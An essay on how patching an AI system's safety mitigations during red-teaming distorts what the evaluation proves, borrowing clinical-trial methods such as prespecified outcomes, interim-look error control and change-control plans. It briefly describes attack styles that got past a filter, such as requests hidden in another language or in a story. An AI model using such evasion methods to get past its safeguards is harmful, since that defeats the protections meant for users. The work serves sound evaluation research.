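# How changing safety mitigations during an evaluation affects what the evaluation can show

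## What a safety evaluation shows and how a patch changes it

A safety evaluation is a test meant to support a claim about how often, or how easily, an AI system behaves unsafely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, run these tests before a release and publish the results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes that every major AI laboratory now does this, and that regulators have begun to use the results as their main empirical evidence when making decisions.

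Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs and situations that make the system behave unsafely. When they find some, the developer usually changes a mitigation, which is anything that reduces unsafe behaviour, such as safety training, a filter on the answers or a monitor for misuse. A patch is a change to a mitigation made in response to a test result. A campaign is a series of tests of one system, with patches allowed between them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on the web, went through four rounds of patching during its red-teaming.

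After patching, the developer tests again, gets a better result and reports it as evidence of safety. How much to trust the new result depends on which claim it is meant to support.

### The parts of a safety claim

A test could support the claim that version 1 of an assistant, with its filter switched on, gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 percent of attack prompts of a stated kind, and that the test would wrongly pass a worse system at most 5 percent of the time. The claim has five parts: a named system, a population of situations, a scoring rule that decides which answers count as harmful, a threshold, and a degree of confidence.

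Developers often start with a less precise requirement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that they first state what their safeguards must achieve, for example that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. Someone must still turn that goal into a numerical threshold. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use a different measure for their threshold, the amount of expected large-scale harm, which they estimate partly from the hours a red team needs to get round the safeguards.

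Readers most easily overlook the population of attacks that a result is meant to cover. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce unsafe behaviour under the scoring rule. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of this rate. It can describe what happened with the prompts in the test, or it can support an inference about what would happen across a wider population of attacks. Only the inference bears on whether the system is safe to release. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for ability tests in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions, and finds that the second has wider error bars.

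Nor can anyone assume that the test prompts resemble the population. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (Real attackers may of course write prompts much closer to the test collections than ordinary users do. Kaur knows of no large public record of their traffic that would settle it.)

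The threshold and the confidence level determine how many attempts the test needs. If a system fails on a share *p* of the population, its chance of passing all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1 percent, that chance drops below 5 percent at *n* = 299, so a run of 299 attempts without a failure supports the claim above. Kaur estimates that a failure rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 attempts, and one in ten thousand about 30,000.

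All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Kaur counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each probe is shaped by the answer to the last. The unit of counting matters even in a fixed test. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, so the figure counts the prompts that produced harmful answers. Readers can't use it to calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is what users would encounter.

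### One campaign, step by step

Suppose a developer adopts the 1 percent claim for a new assistant. Staff draw 299 prompts at random from a large pool representing the attacks they expect, send each prompt to version 1 once, and have a second model score the answers. Twelve of the 299 attacks succeed, so version 1's attack success rate is 4.0 percent. Because the prompts were chosen at random and were not used to build version 1, this rate is also a fair estimate for the whole pool. Its 95 percent interval is roughly 2 to 7 percent, so version 1 does not meet the 1 percent claim.

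Engineers read the twelve transcripts. Seven of the attacks hide the request in another language, and five place it in a story. The engineers add the twelve prompts to the filter's training data, write an extra instruction about fiction, and call the result version 2. The 4.0 percent figure was measured on version 1, which nobody will release, and version 2 has not yet been measured.

Next the team runs the same 299 prompts against version 2, and none succeeds. This result is accurate for those prompts but nearly useless as an estimate of the failure rate across the pool, because version 2 would score 0 out of 299 in either of two extreme cases. If the filter has only memorised the twelve prompts, version 2 still fails on about 4 percent of the pool. If the patch has completely closed both weaknesses, the true failure rate is near zero.

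Kaur measures the evidence from a clean result in bits. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure draws harmful behaviour from an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result then provides |log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]| bits of evidence per trial. When the patch covers every prompt that ever succeeded, both chances fall towards zero, and so does the evidence. Real patches lie somewhere between blocking only the known prompts and fixing the underlying fault. A retest would still expose a patch that failed on the prompts it targeted or broke something else, but it cannot show how far the repair extends beyond those prompts.

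The developer then reports that the assistant resisted all 299 attacks, and a reader who knows the arithmetic concludes with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. That conclusion would be right if version 1 had resisted every attack, or if the team had frozen version 2 and tested it on 299 newly drawn prompts with the same result, but neither happened. The problem is worse if an engineer loosens the filter the day before launch because it refuses too many harmless questions. The public then gets version 3, and none of the report's results are for that version.

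### Exploratory and confirmatory tests

The first round of this campaign tested a claim about version 1 and supplied the ideas for version 2. Statisticians distinguish these two uses as confirmatory and exploratory. An exploratory test looks for problems or ideas, and its results may guide changes. A confirmatory test checks a claim fixed in advance, on a fixed system, with data that did not shape the system. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) explain in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that separate data are needed because a hypothesis drawn from a data set tends to fit that data set, so a researcher who tests it there will be overconfident in the result. The retest of version 2 resembles a confirmatory test, but it uses data that shaped version 2.

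Safety work needs both exploration and confirmation. Lange and colleagues describe exploration as strong on sensitivity (finding what might be there) and weak on specificity (weeding out false positives), and confirmation as the reverse. A random draw of 299 prompts from a known pool will never turn up a kind of attack that the pool's makers did not imagine, whereas a red-teamer following a hunch might find it in an afternoon. But that search produces a list of failures without a denominator, so it can't give a failure rate, even if every failure on the list is repaired.

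Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most experiments in the field are taken to be confirmatory when they are exploratory. They also treat the distinction as a continuum, which seems right for campaigns because a retest on reworded versions of old attacks falls between the two.

Official guidance on ability tests already separates tuning from final measurement. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by an international network of government evaluators, tells testers to use two to five items for free experiment, 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for a single final measurement. It lists tuning on the final items among the most common and consequential mistakes. The document does not cover red-teaming, and it deals with testers adjusting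 the test, whereas in a red-teaming campaign the developer adjusts the system, but the same reasoning applies.

### How results get into the system

Test results can shape a system by three routes, and precautions that block one often leave the others open.

In the simplest case, the developer trains on the test items by adding successful attacks, or close paraphrases of them, to the data for the model's safety training or for a filter, as with the twelve prompts above.

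Choosing among patches by their scores can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the team builds two equally good patches, each leaving a failure rate of 2 percent across the pool. On 299 prompts, each patch should fail about six times on average, but by chance one fails on three prompts and the other on eight. The team keeps the first and reports a failure rate of 1 percent. The reported rate is too low, even though no test item has entered any training data, because the team selected the patch whose result happened to be better by chance.

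In the third route, an engineer reads a transcript, sees how the attack worked, and rewrites an instruction or rethinks a policy. People learn the most from red-teaming this way, but this influence is also the hardest to trace because training logs don't record engineers' ideas.

If a developer removes all test items from the training data, the system can't train on them, but engineers can still tailor changes to the items, and the developer can still select versions by their scores. Hiding the items from the engineers and giving them only a total score prevents the tailoring but not the selection. To prevent all three, the final test needs items whose results nobody has used in any decision about the system.

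### What else can change in mid-campaign

The test items, the scorer and the pass threshold may change during an evaluation, as well as the system itself, and each change undermines the evaluation's conclusion in a different way.

When any part of a system changes, including the software around the model, earlier results no longer apply to the version that people will use. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models through four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, which is software that lets a model work on larger tasks. One scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. *Towards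 a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, accordingly recommends a separate verdict on safeguards for each major form of deployment rather than one per model.

Changing the test items changes the population, so the old and new rates measure different things, though the change may still improve the test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included many that no policy would forbid answering, such as a question about how adult websites sell subscriptions. Deleting these prompts halfway through a campaign would improve the test, but it would also lower the attack success rate without any change in the system. Gringras similarly found that the original sycophancy items in a study did not test a safety property. Gringras kept them as a control and added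 a new benchmark through a dated addendum to the study's registered plan, so readers can see what changed and when.

A new scorer changes what counts as a failure. If Gringras had recognised refusals by keywords instead of using a model as judge, four of the study's five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. The number of tries also affects the result. A prompt with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a team that allows many tries before the patch and only one after it will see a steep fall in the measured success rate even if the patch has no effect.

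A patch can also change a judge's error rates even when the judge itself stays the same. If a judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, a system whose true rate of harmful answers is α will on average have a measured rate of TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured rates are 60 percent and 46 percent, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems' answers. Their example compares two products, but the same problem can arise when comparing a model before and after a patch. A patch that alters the style of the answers could produce a similar drop in the measured rate without making the model safer.

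Changing the threshold after seeing the results makes the verdict uninformative, even though the data and the system stay the same. After seeing 12 failures in 299, a developer could set the threshold at 7 percent and claim a pass with 95 percent confidence. But the 5 percent risk of a false pass, a verdict that a system meets the threshold when it does not, holds only if the threshold was chosen without knowledge of the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, therefore asks which thresholds and decision rules the evaluators specified in advance, and which deviations they allowed or documented.

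### Whether patching spoils the evidence

Many practitioners would reply that red-teaming exists to find problems so that somebody can fix them, and that leaving a known vulnerability open for the sake of a clean statistic would be perverse. Microsoft recommends "break-fix" cycles, repeated rounds of red-teaming and mitigation that let defences keep pace with new threats. The company's researchers, quoted in SC Media, would continue the rounds until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. They think nobody can guarantee safety, so the practical aim is to make a successful attack as costly as possible. Even critics of attack success rates accept much of this. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where one harmful answer is enough to show that the system can produce it, regardless of sample size.

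The opposing view is that a result obtained while patching cannot also prove that the system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low, and notes that outcomes depend on the red team's members, instructions and number of attack rounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but lists missed vulnerabilities as a weakness. A red team may stop succeeding because the system has become robust or because the team has run out of ideas.

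The two sides disagree less about patching than about how a break-fix cycle ends. If the rule is to continue "until the system is robust", somebody has to judge when it is. That judgment requires confirmatory testing, and the tests that guided the patches are poorly suited to it. The case for patching is still sound, but it doesn't make the final test result in the series reliable evidence of robustness.

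Clymer and colleagues describe a middle option, in which a hypothetical developer counts rapid patching as one of the safeguards under test. During the evaluation, the developer updates the safeguards after every three red-team requests that are fulfilled, or every 24 hours; after release, it updates them every 24 hours. They justify the difference by arguing that novice attackers gain little from more than three answers a day. Apart from this patching, the developer does not train on the red team's queries, so that the safeguards do not "overfit" to its strategies. The result measures the system and the developer's patching together, which is a coherent thing to measure, but it applies to the real world only if patching works as well after release. During the test, the developer learns of every successful attack, whereas after release it learns of an attack only when a classifier catches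 it, someone reports it online or someone claims a bounty for it, and an attacker with a working method has good reason to keep it secret.

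## What clinical trials do about early looks and mid-trial changes

Researchers who run drug trials face much the same pressures as a team that patches a model between tests. Results arrive over months or years, and there may be good reasons to act on them early, but the researchers must still tell a regulator at the end whether the drug works. Statisticians and regulators have spent more than half a century working out which results a trial team may look at, and what it may change, before the trial ends.

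In a typical trial, doctors randomly assign patients to a new drug or a comparison treatment, then compare the two groups on an outcome such as death within a year. Regulators guard most strictly against false positives, where a useless drug is judged to work. A false positive corresponds to a false pass in a safety evaluation. By convention, a trial of a useless drug may have at most a 5 percent chance of producing a "significant" difference.

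### Naming the outcome before seeing the results

Before the first patient joins, the investigators write a protocol. It specifies the primary outcome (the one that decides whether the trial succeeds), the number of patients and the method of analysis. They also list the planned outcomes in a dated entry in a public register.

Investigators fix a trial's outcomes, sample size and analysis in advance mainly because choosing them after seeing the data makes a false positive more likely. If they compare the groups on twelve unrelated outcomes, each at the 5 percent significance level, and the drug does nothing, they have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of finding at least one significant difference. Outcomes in a real trial overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but it remains well above 5 percent if the investigators can choose the main outcome after seeing the results. Fixing the sample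 size prevents them from stopping when the results happen to look good, and fixing the analysis prevents them from trying several ways of handling patients who dropped out and keeping the one most favorable to the drug.

Investigators often depart from these plans without telling readers. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of late 2015 against its protocol or register entry. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76 percent of the 97 prespecified primary outcomes and 55 percent of the prespecified secondary outcomes. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to disclose such changes.

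Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

These counts measure bad reporting, not how many trials reached a false conclusion. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring that. It found eight studies that had examined how switching affected statistical significance, and in about half the trials the switch favoured a significant result.

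CONSORT lets investigators change an outcome after a trial has begun if they report the change and give the reason. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted every declared change as correct reporting. They also added two outcomes to their own study near its end and disclosed the additions. A developer who replaces a faulty scoring rule halfway through an evaluation could meet the same standard by reporting the change and explaining it. But a registered plan protects readers only if somebody compares it with the final report, which took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

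### How early looks inflate the error rate

An interim analysis, or look, is an analysis of a study's results before its planned end. If investigators take a look after each fifth of the patients, apply the usual 5 percent test each time, and stop as soon as the difference is significant, a useless drug has five chances to appear effective.

*Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how repeated looks raise the chance of a false positive. For normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks, the chance is 5 percent with one look, 8.3 percent with two, 14.2 percent with five and 19.3 percent with ten. Five tests on separate groups of patients would have a higher chance, 22.6 percent (1 − 0.95⁵), than five looks at one trial, because each look includes all the earlier data. The results at an earlier look *i* and a later look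 *j* have a correlation of √(*i*/*j*), so a trial with no significant result at the fourth look will probably not have one at the fifth. The chance still rises with every look, and investigators who never stopped looking would eventually find a significant result for any useless drug.

A stricter significance threshold at each look brings the overall false-positive rate back down. In 1974 Klim McPherson showed, for one scenario with ten looks, that a threshold of 1.07 percent at each look would hold the overall rate at 5 percent. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he also insisted that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks.

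Early stopping also distorts the estimated size of an effect. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration wrote with its counterparts abroad, explains that such trials are more likely to stop when the data are extreme, so the reported benefit tends to be too large. It also warns that enlarging a trial after seeing the estimated effect, and then analysing it in the ordinary way, can more than double the false positive rate.

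A safety team can make the same mistake with a single version of a model by running attacks in batches and stopping as soon as the running score meets the threshold. This gives an unsafe system repeated chances to pass. Patching between batches adds another problem, because each batch then tests a different system.

### Sharing out the 5 percent

Statisticians measure the strength of a result by *z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5 percent level requires *z* to be above 1.96 or below −1.96. A trial with several looks needs a higher threshold, and the two best-known methods set it differently.

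Stuart Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same bar at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's, from 1979, begins with a very high bar and lowers it as the data accumulate. At look *k* of *K*, their bar is *c*√(*K*/*k*), where *c* is the number that keeps the false positive rate of the whole trial at 5 percent. With five equally spaced looks, *c* is 2.04 and the two methods give these boundaries:

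| Look | Share of patients | Pocock, *z* needed | *p*-value | O'Brien-Fleming, *z* needed | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

If *z* reaches 3.0 at the second look, investigators using Pocock's boundary stop the trial and declare success, while those using O'Brien and Fleming's continue. If *z* crosses neither boundary early and finishes at 2.2, the trial succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary but fails under Pocock's, even though 2.2 would be significant in an ordinary single test.

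Pocock's method therefore makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a significant result at the final analysis. To keep a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect in a trial with five looks, researchers must plan for about 21 percent more patients under Pocock's method than in a trial with no early looks, and about 3 percent more under O'Brien-Fleming.

Both methods assume that the investigators know the number and spacing of the looks beforehand, which is awkward when patients enrol slowly or a meeting slips. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed the assumption in 1983 with what they called alpha spending. "Alpha" is the permitted false positive rate, and the investigators treat it as a budget:

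1. Before the trial, they choose a function α(*t*) for how much of the 5 percent they may have used up once a fraction *t* of the data is in. It starts at zero and reaches 5 percent at *t* = 1. One function that behaves much like Pocock's boundary is α(*t*) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*).
2. At the first look, they work out α(*t*) for the data they actually have. With 20 percent of the data it is 1.48 percent, so they stop only if the *p*-value is below 0.0148. Had the look come late, with 30 percent of the data, the allowance would have been 2.08 percent.
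3. At the second look, they subtract what they have already spent. With 40 percent of the data the function allows 2.62 percent in total, which leaves 1.14 percent. Software finds the bar that a useless drug would have a 1.14 percent chance of crossing now, having failed to cross the earlier one.
4. They repeat the subtraction at each look until the data or the budget run out.

Researchers may reschedule early looks at the data, but they may not add one because the last result was close. The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results.

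Stopping a trial because the drug seems hopeless, known as stopping for futility, is different because it can't produce a false claim that the drug works. The FDA draft generally recommends "nonbinding" futility rules, which investigators may override without raising the false positive rate. Similarly, a safety team can abandon a failing test at any time and start patching without increasing the risk that the tested version wrongly passes. The danger comes from later versions, because each one gets another chance to pass wrongly.

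### Who sees the interim results

Statistical boundaries do not correct for changes in how people behave once they know how a trial is going. Doctors who hear that a drug looks weak may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and patients may stop taking it. The FDA draft describes these effects as hard to predict and impossible to adjust for. Somebody must still check the results during the trial, because they may already show that some patients are receiving an inferior treatment, as the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* points out.

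Trials give interim results to an independent data monitoring committee. Its members have no other role in the trial and no conflicts of interest, such as a job at the company paying for it. They see the outcomes for each treatment group and recommend whether to stop the trial, continue it or make a planned change. The company, doctors and patients do not see the outcomes by group.

Even a recommendation to change the sample size can reveal the interim results. If the protocol contains a formula that sets the final number of patients from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and learns the new number can work out the effect. E20 suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that a wide range of results leads to the same one, or keeping the formula in a confidential document.

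Unlike trials that keep interim results confidential, red-teaming normally shares its findings along the way, because engineers need to read successful attacks to defend against them. A company's red team could keep sending transcripts to the engineers while an outside group held a separate set of attacks for the final decision and released only a verdict. If that group reported an exact score after every patch, the engineers could use the scores to choose among patches, much as someone could use a revised sample size to work out a trial's interim result.

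### What regulators let a trial change

Drug companies follow common rules from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and industry. Under its 1998 statistics guideline, E9, investigators must describe every interim analysis in the protocol. They can add an unforeseen one only by amending the protocol before anyone sees the results by treatment group. If they change patient entry criteria, they must do so without seeing those results and amend the protocol to cover any statistical consequences.

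The E20 guideline covers adaptive designs, in which investigators plan the possible changes before the trial begins and choose among them using interim data. They may plan to stop early, enlarge the trial, focus on one group of patients, drop a dose or alter the share of patients who receive each treatment. The protocol sets out when they will examine the interim data, the rule they expect to follow and an analysis that accounts for that rule. The guideline does not cover unplanned changes, even if the monitoring committee proposes them after an unexpected result.

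ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline in June 2025, and the FDA took comments on it until 1 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 the ICH Assembly finalised a different guideline, on good clinical practice (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026), so E20 was still a draft ahead of the Assembly's next meeting in November. Existing national guidance applies until ICH finalises E20. In the United States, that includes the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs for drugs, whose concepts the agency also considers useful for exploratory trials, according to the trade summary *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*.

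*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies object to the draft's requirement that they justify an adaptive design when a conventional one seems to need less explanation. The drafters argue that the extra scrutiny is warranted because each planned change adds uncertainty about whether the result can be interpreted. They want companies to settle most open questions in exploratory trials first.

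One of the draft's examples resembles choosing between patches. A company starts a trial with two doses, drops one after an interim analysis, and then confirms that the other works. The dose that looked better at the interim will, on average, have benefited from chance, so the analysis must correct for the choice. The company may depart from its rule for choosing the dose, for instance if the higher dose proves unexpectedly harmful, as long as its statistical method allows for such departures. But the protocol named both doses before the trial began. An adaptive design of this kind does not let the company create a third dose in response to the interim results and then count the data from the other two as evidence for it.

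Medical devices are closer to software, because engineers often improve a device while doctors are studying it. US regulations generally require the sponsor of a device study to get FDA approval before changing the device or the study plan. However, the sponsor can make a developmental change immediately if it responds to information from the study and does not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. The sponsor must then notify the FDA within five working days.

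Even if a sponsor has permission to change the device, whether it may pool patients from before and after the change is a separate question. Pooling makes sense if the change, such as a new casing colour, could not plausibly affect the outcome, or if there is good evidence that the two versions perform alike. Otherwise the pooled figure describes neither version. In the previous section's example campaign, version 1 failed on 12 of 299 prompts (4.0 percent) and version 2 on none, but the pooled failure rate is 2.0 percent.

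Finding "no significant difference" between versions doesn't justify pooling their results, since a small study can miss a real difference. Trialists instead use equivalence tests, in which they choose a margin in advance and check whether the data rule out any larger difference. Gringras applied this method to AI safety benchmarks with a margin of two percentage points, and found that two of the three scaffolds were equivalent to using the models directly. But this result was an average over models and benchmarks, and it hid large differences in particular combinations, so even a successful equivalence test can lead evaluators to pool results that should be kept separate.

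For patched models, showing that two versions are equivalent so that their results can be pooled nearly always takes more attempts than pooling saves. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 percent of attacks, and a team wants to show that their failure rates differ by less than one percentage point. By the standard formula, it needs about 1,700 attempts on each version for an 80 percent chance of showing this. Estimating the new version's failure rate alone, to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, takes about 380. Pooling is worthwhile when each observation is a patient who took two years to recruit, but attack prompts are usually easy enough to run that the team can test the new version from scratch.

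### Approving a class of changes in advance

The FDA has a separate arrangement for AI software that will keep changing after it reaches the market. A program that checks photographs for signs of skin cancer may improve as its maker trains it on more photographs, but a full regulatory submission for every update would be slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets the maker instead ask for approval of the device and a set of future changes together. The current version, from August 2025, keeps this approach and applies it to all the main routes by which devices reach the US market.

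The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. A modification protocol gives the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the maker will manage data, retrain the software and evaluate its performance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release an update that follows it without a new submission. *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, on the legal news site Mondaq, notes that some changes still need a new submission.

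An AI developer could write such a plan for a filter that blocks harmful requests. The plan might permit weekly retraining on newly discovered attacks, but no change to the filter's architecture or to the model behind it. The developer would test each new filter on 500 attacks that the filter's engineers had never seen and on 2,000 harmless questions, and the plan would state how many errors of each kind would stop the filter's release. A rewritten safety policy or a new model would fall outside the plan and require a full evaluation. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer, who counts rapid patching as one of the safeguards, would have to specify much the same things.

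This is the closest thing in medical regulation to a rule for patching, because the regulator authorises a process for making and testing changes as well as a finished product. But it has weaknesses as a model for campaigns. Safety engineers often cannot describe a patch in advance, because they do not yet know what attack it will have to stop. A plan can also let software deteriorate over many updates if each one may be slightly worse than the last and still pass, a problem that biostatisticians call bio-creep.

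### How far the analogy goes

Gringras, who trained as a doctor, holds that blinding and equivalence testing "transfer directly to AI safety evaluation". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that measure what people can do with AI help, is more cautious. It notes that many existing guidelines assume an intervention that stays the same, whereas companies update AI systems continually. It lists a model update during a study as a threat to the study's validity and advises researchers to pin the version, meaning that everyone in the study uses the same one.

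Both positions can be right, because trial rules protect against different things. Some rules guard against the people who run a study stopping at a convenient moment, choosing a flattering outcome or scoring generously. Engineers and evaluators have the same weaknesses, so those rules apply to evaluations with little change. A developer can state the claim, the scoring rule and the threshold in advance and report any departures. It can also hide from the scorers which version produced an answer, although that will not help if an automated judge makes different errors on the two versions' answers.

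Random assignment also applies to safety evaluations, and developers could use it more than they do. A trial compares its groups over the same period, whereas a red-teaming campaign usually tests one version after another, for example version 1 in March and version 2 in April. If the red team was tired or short of ideas by April, the attack success rate would have fallen even without a patch. Developers could separate the patch's effect from changes in the team by randomly assigning each attacker to the old or new version during the same weeks, without telling them which one they have.

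The error budget also survives, with different sums. Suppose a developer produces five versions in turn, tests each on 299 new prompts, and releases the first to pass without a failure. If every version really fails on 1 percent of attacks, each has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that one of them passes is 22 percent. This is higher than the 14.2 percent for five looks at one trial because the batches share no data. The developer could allow each version a 1 percent chance of a false pass instead, which would keep the total below 5 percent and raise the requirement from 299 clean attempts to 459. (Anytime-valid tests, which permit a look after every observation, offer another way of controlling the error.)

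Early looks may be less necessary in safety evaluations than in medicine. A trial's monitoring committee has to look early because patients on the inferior treatment could be suffering, but no one is harmed if a safety team finishes testing an unreleased model before reading the score. Safety teams feel pressure to look early because of release dates and computing bills.

Other trial methods assume that the drug stays the same, so they fail in an evaluation where the system changes. Investigators can pool patients from before and after an interim analysis because everyone took the same compound. Statistical methods can combine evidence from two stages even when the design changes between them. But if evaluators naively applied such a method to a system before and after a patch, it could show only that at least one version met the threshold, without showing which. A patched system therefore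 needs its own confirmatory test, or an approved plan that specifies which changes don't require a full one.

In most trials, the disease does not adapt to the trial protocol, so a drug that worked on a fair sample of patients will probably work on similar patients next year. (Bacteria and viruses evolve, so the analogy is closer for antibiotics and flu vaccines.) People who want to misuse a model study its defences and share what works, so next year's attacks may differ from the sample because of the patch itself. A larger sample or a stricter stopping boundary does not correct for that. The nearest substitutes are to let testers study the new defence and adapt to it before the final test, and to date the result and test again after release.

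An AI system can also memorise test items that leak into it, whereas a drug would work just as well for the patients in a trial even if its chemist knew all their outcomes. Trials have never needed a rule against memorisation, since each new trial recruits new patients anyway. AI developers can easily reuse old prompts, so they have to make a deliberate effort to obtain new ones.

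## How repeated testing biases the score of a patched model

A developer who keeps patching and testing a model can report too low a failure rate, even if nobody trains on the test items. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) separates three causes in its study of AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score well. Selection means choosing the version with the best score. Repeated testing means giving many versions a chance to pass. Adaptive dependence arises when results on a set of items shape later versions that are tested on the same items. Selection and repeated testing cause errors even if every test uses new items, and standard corrections can handle both. Adaptive dependence comes only from reusing items and is much harder to correct.

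### Choosing the best-looking patch

Suppose a team builds 20 patches for the same weakness, and each leaves the model unsafe on 10 percent of the attacks in the population. The team tests each patch on its own random sample of 200 attacks. The measured rates average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 6.0 percent (6.2 by an exact binomial calculation). If the team releases the patch with the lowest score, it will report a rate of about 6 percent when the true rate is still 10.

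The best score falls slowly, from an average of 7.6 percent with five patches to 5.1 percent with a hundred. Larger tests reduce the bias, so with 2,000 attacks per patch the best of 20 would score about 8.8 percent. Testing every patch on the same 200 attacks also reduces the bias if the patches tend to fail on the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the best of 20 would average about 7 percent. Patches to a single model probably have correlated scores, since *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that even separate models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions.

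Choosing the best of several scores can inflate a result even when the models tested are identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer free to publish only the better score would have gained four places by luck. The paper also reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

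Choosing the patch with the lowest score biases the reported score but does not make the released model worse. When patches really differ, the one with the lowest score is still the best guess for the safest. Retesting the chosen patch on new attacks removes this bias, and in the example would give a score of 10 percent on average.

### Testing until something passes

Repeated testing raises the chance that a patched model passes by luck. If passing requires no failures in 299 new attempts, a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 4.95 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 22 percent, as calculated in the previous section. If the developer tries ten patches in turn that leave the failure rate unchanged, each on new attempts, the chance that at least one passes rises to 1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹⁰, or 39.8 percent. A developer who kept going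 until one passed would need about 20 such patches on average.

As long as the attempts are new each time, the developer can adjust for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error budget among the tests, as in the previous section. With a total budget of 5 percent, ten versions require 528 clean attempts each instead of 299, and a hundred versions require 757 each. The developer has to set the maximum number of versions beforehand and count abandoned versions toward it.

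A false pass can also affect later tests. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a system that automates recommender-system experiments, points out that a wrongly accepted change becomes the baseline for later changes. If a useless fourth patch passes, engineers will build the fifth on top of it and compare the two.

### When patches depend on the test items

Good attack prompts are scarce, so teams reuse them. Reuse biases the score because engineers design patches in response to results, even though a patch that changes nothing would usually fail on the same prompts as before. In the first section's campaign, they built version 2 from the twelve prompts that had defeated version 1. If the team had drawn a different 299 prompts, different attacks would have succeeded and version 2 would have been a different system. Version 2 therefore depends on the test set, as does every later version that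 responds to its results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes this as violating a condition for generalization, that the evaluation data and the tested model must be independent.

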